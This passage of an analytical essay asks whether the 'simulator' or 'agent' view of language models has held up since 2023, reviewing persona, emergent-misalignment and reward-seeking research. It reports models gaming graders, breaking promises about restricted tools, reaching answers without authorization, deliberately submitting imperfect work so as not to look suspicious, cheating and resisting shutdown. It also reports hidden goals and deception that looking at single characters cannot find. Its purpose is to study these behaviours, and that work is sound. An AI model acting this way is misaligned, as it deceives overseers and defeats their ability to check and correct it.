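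His evidence from real models included OpenAI's sentiment neuron of 2017 and a study he did with two colleagues. After they changed a language model's internal representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. He also cited a test of questions that people often answer wrongly online. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3 answered truthfully about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of speaker each prompt suggested.

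Andreas was more cautious than Janus. He emphasized how often models fail, and opened with a contradictory sample in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also ate it throughout childhood because she always made it. That sample came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so it is weaker evidence about base models. Andreas also had a different purpose from Janus. He hoped text prediction would provide a starting point for building agents, and he didn't discuss whether a predictor would try to influence the world.

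He probably reached his view independently. The paper doesn't cite "Simulators", and it thanks reviewers for a conference held that December for comments on an early version, so he had probably written a draft before Janus's essay appeared. Janus also added a note crediting *Social Simulacra*, from August 2022, as the first published work Janus had seen that discussed GPT in these terms. That paper used GPT-3 to invent the members of planned online communities.

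The idea therefore didn't depend on one author. Philosophers, fiction writers and a language researcher came to parts of it within 31 months of GPT-3. They weren't entirely independent, because people had been talking casually about language models "simulating" people for much of that time. The current use of the words "simulator" and "simulacrum" depends far more on Janus.

It is less clear how far the idea depended on the technology. All of these people had access to GPT-3 or similar models, and Janus and Gwern both wrote that GPT-3 had changed their minds. But Andreas's encyclopedia experiment used the same general type of network that Graves used for handwriting in 2013. Somebody could have run the experiment then, though they would have had little reason to think the result mattered.

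## Whether the simulator view or the agent view has proved right, 2023 to 2026

Failing to foresee the simulator view was a mistake only to the extent that the view is right. Some critics think it misdescribes even base models, which are trained only to predict text. Since GPT-3, companies have also used far more reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to produce the goal-directed agent that earlier writers expected.

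### Predicting a writer and being one

In April 2023 Yudkowsky argued in a short post that language models are predictors rather than imitators. He asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this would take more intelligence than the cleverest person who wrote any of it had.

Yudkowsky suggested that the internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 8,633. With longer numbers, factoring becomes very hard while multiplying stays easy. Scientific papers pose a similar problem, as Byrnes had noticed in 2019 with his example of the treated cell. Yudkowsky concluded that models are trained on a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising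 if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

The argument is sound, but it barely weakens the five claims overall. Predicting text well still requires modelling people, even if it requires much else, and Janus had allowed for a model more capable than any of its characters. The argument does weaken the second claim, that training a system only to predict doesn't make it try to influence the world. A network that reasons better than everyone it predicts, and does so by unfamiliar methods, could more easily develop aims by accident, a possibility that Janus had set aside by assumption.

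One reviewer of "Simulators" on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky's post showed that the essay's core thesis was wrong. The reviewer wrote that many of the essay's sentences make sense only if something is stepping a simulation forward through time. Another reader agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work that way inside, but thought the essay had captured the most surprising development in recent AI, whatever word Janus chose for it. A commenter defending the essay replied with the modest reading, in which "simulation" means generating text, not running a miniature Earth inside the network.

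This reply makes the view defensible by limiting what it claims. As another commenter objected, what kind of character a trained model has is an empirical question, and deciding what to call the model doesn't settle it. People who defend the modest definition risk then drawing conclusions that need a stronger claim, for example about how ChatGPT will behave.

### The assistant as a character

The fullest current statement of the stronger claim is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Marks and colleagues hold that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while it trains on prediction, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, people who use Claude are mostly talking to that character. They do not present the idea as new, and the predecessors they name date from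 2022 onwards, beginning with Janus and Andreas.

They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, using the same calculation as for the unsigned letters. Suppose a model gives 99% weight to a decent Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. When asked for a program, the decent one leaves a hidden security hole 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time. One training example with such a hole raises the weight of the malicious character to 23%, and two raise it to 90%. If the user had asked for a hole, perhaps for a class on computer security, both characters would have supplied one and the weights would hardly change.

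Real models behave roughly like this. In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This broad change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use 19th-century names for birds sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were living then. It gave the number of American states as 38, as a person who used those bird names probably would have.

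Evidence from inside the networks favours the character explanation over the possibility that training makes crude changes that spill over everywhere. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became malicious after narrow training of this kind, researchers found that one internal feature controlled much of the change. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening it made the bad behaviour more or less common.

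Marks and colleagues also ran an experiment that counts against the simplest version of their view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

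The base model predicted the coin flip as a neutral predictor should. The trained model didn't, even though the sentence was the user's, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences, it may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. The result fits the simulator view of base models well, but shows that the view needs amending for the products built from them.

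### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character. They don't claim that this character is one consistent person in every conversation, that the network portrays it accurately, or that the network always stays in character.

In one extreme view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the opposite view, it has no goals and is like an operating system on which the characters run. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file. Base models behave this way, and Marks and colleagues count the result as evidence against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view.

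They also describe a possibility in between, where something simple chooses among the characters. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose its developers reward it for answering well but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say he doesn't know. Both give the user a false impression, but nobody could find the deception in the second case by studying the characters one at a time.

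In 2025 nostalgebraist raised a different problem in the essay "the void". The developers of the first assistants asked a base model to continue conversations with a helpful AI that didn't yet exist. They gave this character a few desirable traits but little of the history a novelist would provide, so the model had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people said about AI. For example, when Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard goal of dangerous machines in writing about AI risk.

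A thin character can also be inconsistent. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor following contradictory stage directions, since the model may expect the Assistant both to be right and to say no to questions that look like tricks. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can attribute almost any strange behaviour to a bad performance. More troublingly, a reader of "the void" observed that models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist shutdown, although the Assistant says it wouldn't when asked, so training hasn't produced quite the character the developers described.

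A 2026 paper on AI identity moves further from the simulator view. It argues that people's behaviour depends partly on who they think they are, which they infer from their past actions and can reconsider. Picking from a fixed set of personalities describes this poorly, and may come to describe AI systems poorly too. An AI could see itself as the network's parameters, a character, a single conversation or a whole family of models. Its answer affects the old argument that almost any agent will try to survive. An AI that identifies with its parameters has a reason to stop people from deleting them, while one that identifies with a character might accept the deletion if the next model plays the same character. The researchers report that telling a model which of these it is can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

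### Models that side with their grader

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reward can produce a goal-directed agent without any characters, and programs like AlphaGo Zero are examples. With language models, it is less clear whether reward mostly refines a character or builds something new.

Most of the recent evidence concerns reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from the better-known problem of reward-hacking. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, which it can do without any concept of a score. A model seeks reward when it works out what would score well and does it. A reward-seeking model may still behave well. For example, it may decide not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice.

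This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, since a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user will usually do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model took to be true about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, proceeded as follows:

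1. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts saying that the automatic grader rewards one style of programming while users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model to predict these documents, and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

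A model that ignores its grader has no reason to change its behavior when the grader's taste changes between the two copies. Naming someone who disagrees with the grader matters because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please a user, one a grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the comparison correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

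They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When neither party was the grader, the preference between them changed comparatively little.

In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

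This is good evidence that reward can make a model care, in practice, about satisfying its grader. It is uncertain how general the effect is, because the comparison comes from one training run, the trend varied between tasks, and these versions of o3 were not the product people used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a student's project on a different model, so it limits the o3 result more than it contradicts it.

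The experiment also depends on the kind of learning that the simulator view emphasizes. The researchers changed the model's behaviour by training it to predict documents, and Marks and colleagues cite similar experiments as evidence that models simulate characters. In one, a model that had read that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to respond as Pangolin, without having seen an example. Højmark and colleagues guarded against simple imitation by leaving out any description of AI models adopting the preferred behaviour. But they couldn't rule out that the reward-seeker is itself a character, since human writing contains many students who study only what will be on the exam.

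### Why varied training favours reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its high-scoring attempts, including habits that didn't contribute to the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system where the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

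Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that making training more varied, without changing the total amount, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, as a simplification, that training consists of 1,000 attempts, and that after every 100, the weight of any strategy that scored well in them doubles. At the start, a habit suited to one task has 100 times the weight of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants.

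- With one task, both strategies double ten times, so the habit stays 100 times ahead.
- With two tasks, each task's own habit gets 500 attempts and doubles five times. The general strategy still doubles ten times, because it gains from both tasks, and the habit's lead shrinks to about 3 to 1.
- With ten tasks, each habit doubles only once. The general strategy ends up about five times ahead of every habit.

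The example assumes that the general strategy scores as well as the habits and that practice on one task strengthens the general strategy on all the others. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Hubinger and colleagues used much the same reasoning in their 2019 account of internal search. That account fits models trained by reward better than it fit base models, because reward training can reinforce a strategy for its results.

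None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Changing the prompts used in training can help models with good motivations score nearly as well as reward-seeking ones.

### Wrong, or early

These results support two readings of the old assumption that advanced AI would be a single goal-directed agent. The people who held it may have been wrong about the first general systems, or they may have described a later stage correctly and been wrong only in expecting it to come first.

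The argument that they were wrong starts with base models. GPT-3 could write programs, translate and argue, yet nobody could find a stable aim in it or any of the drives that Omohundro had predicted. The assistants that followed don't look much like the agents he described either. Much of their behaviour makes sense if one asks what a certain kind of person would do, and their faults often resemble human ones. Marks and colleagues did not notice this question becoming less useful during 2025, although companies greatly increased other kinds of training that year.

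Even reward-seeking differs from the goal those writers had in mind. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a tendency that a model shows in some settings and not in others. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. It cheated on graded work but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Its behaviour changed with the context, as a simulacrum's does. In an essay on how training selects motivations, Redwood Research argues that a motivation can be as narrow as closing every bracket one opens, and needn't amount to a long-term goal.

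The case for calling the agent theorists early is that companies later built agents, for the reasons Gwern gave in 2016. Companies reward models for results, and some of the models now take into account whatever determines the reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reader of Bostrom or Omohundro would have found this less surprising than a reader of "Simulators". Bostrom's theses also apply only to agents, so a few years of capable systems without goals don't refute them.

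This defence works better for Bostrom than for those who made unconditional forecasts. Anyone can save a failed prediction by moving it to a later stage, and most of these writers gave no sign that they expected an earlier one. Calling it a mistake "only" about the order also understates it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought human values were too complicated to write out by hand, and looked for indirect ways to give them to a machine. Developers instead started with a network that could already portray people with nearly any values, then tried to make one of those people dependable.

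The two readings are compatible about what has happened so far, since one is mainly about systems trained to predict and the other about systems trained by reward. They lead to different predictions about what the agents will become. If a model's goals belong to a character, developers can influence them through the stories and examples the model learns from. If enough training by reward produces goals that belong to no character, the older arguments will apply to the network itself. The coin experiment and the o3 results both show training moving models away from neutral prediction, but neither shows a network with one goal that it pursues in every context. For now, the early writers look right that companies would push AI toward becoming agents, but wrong about the kind of system companies would start from.
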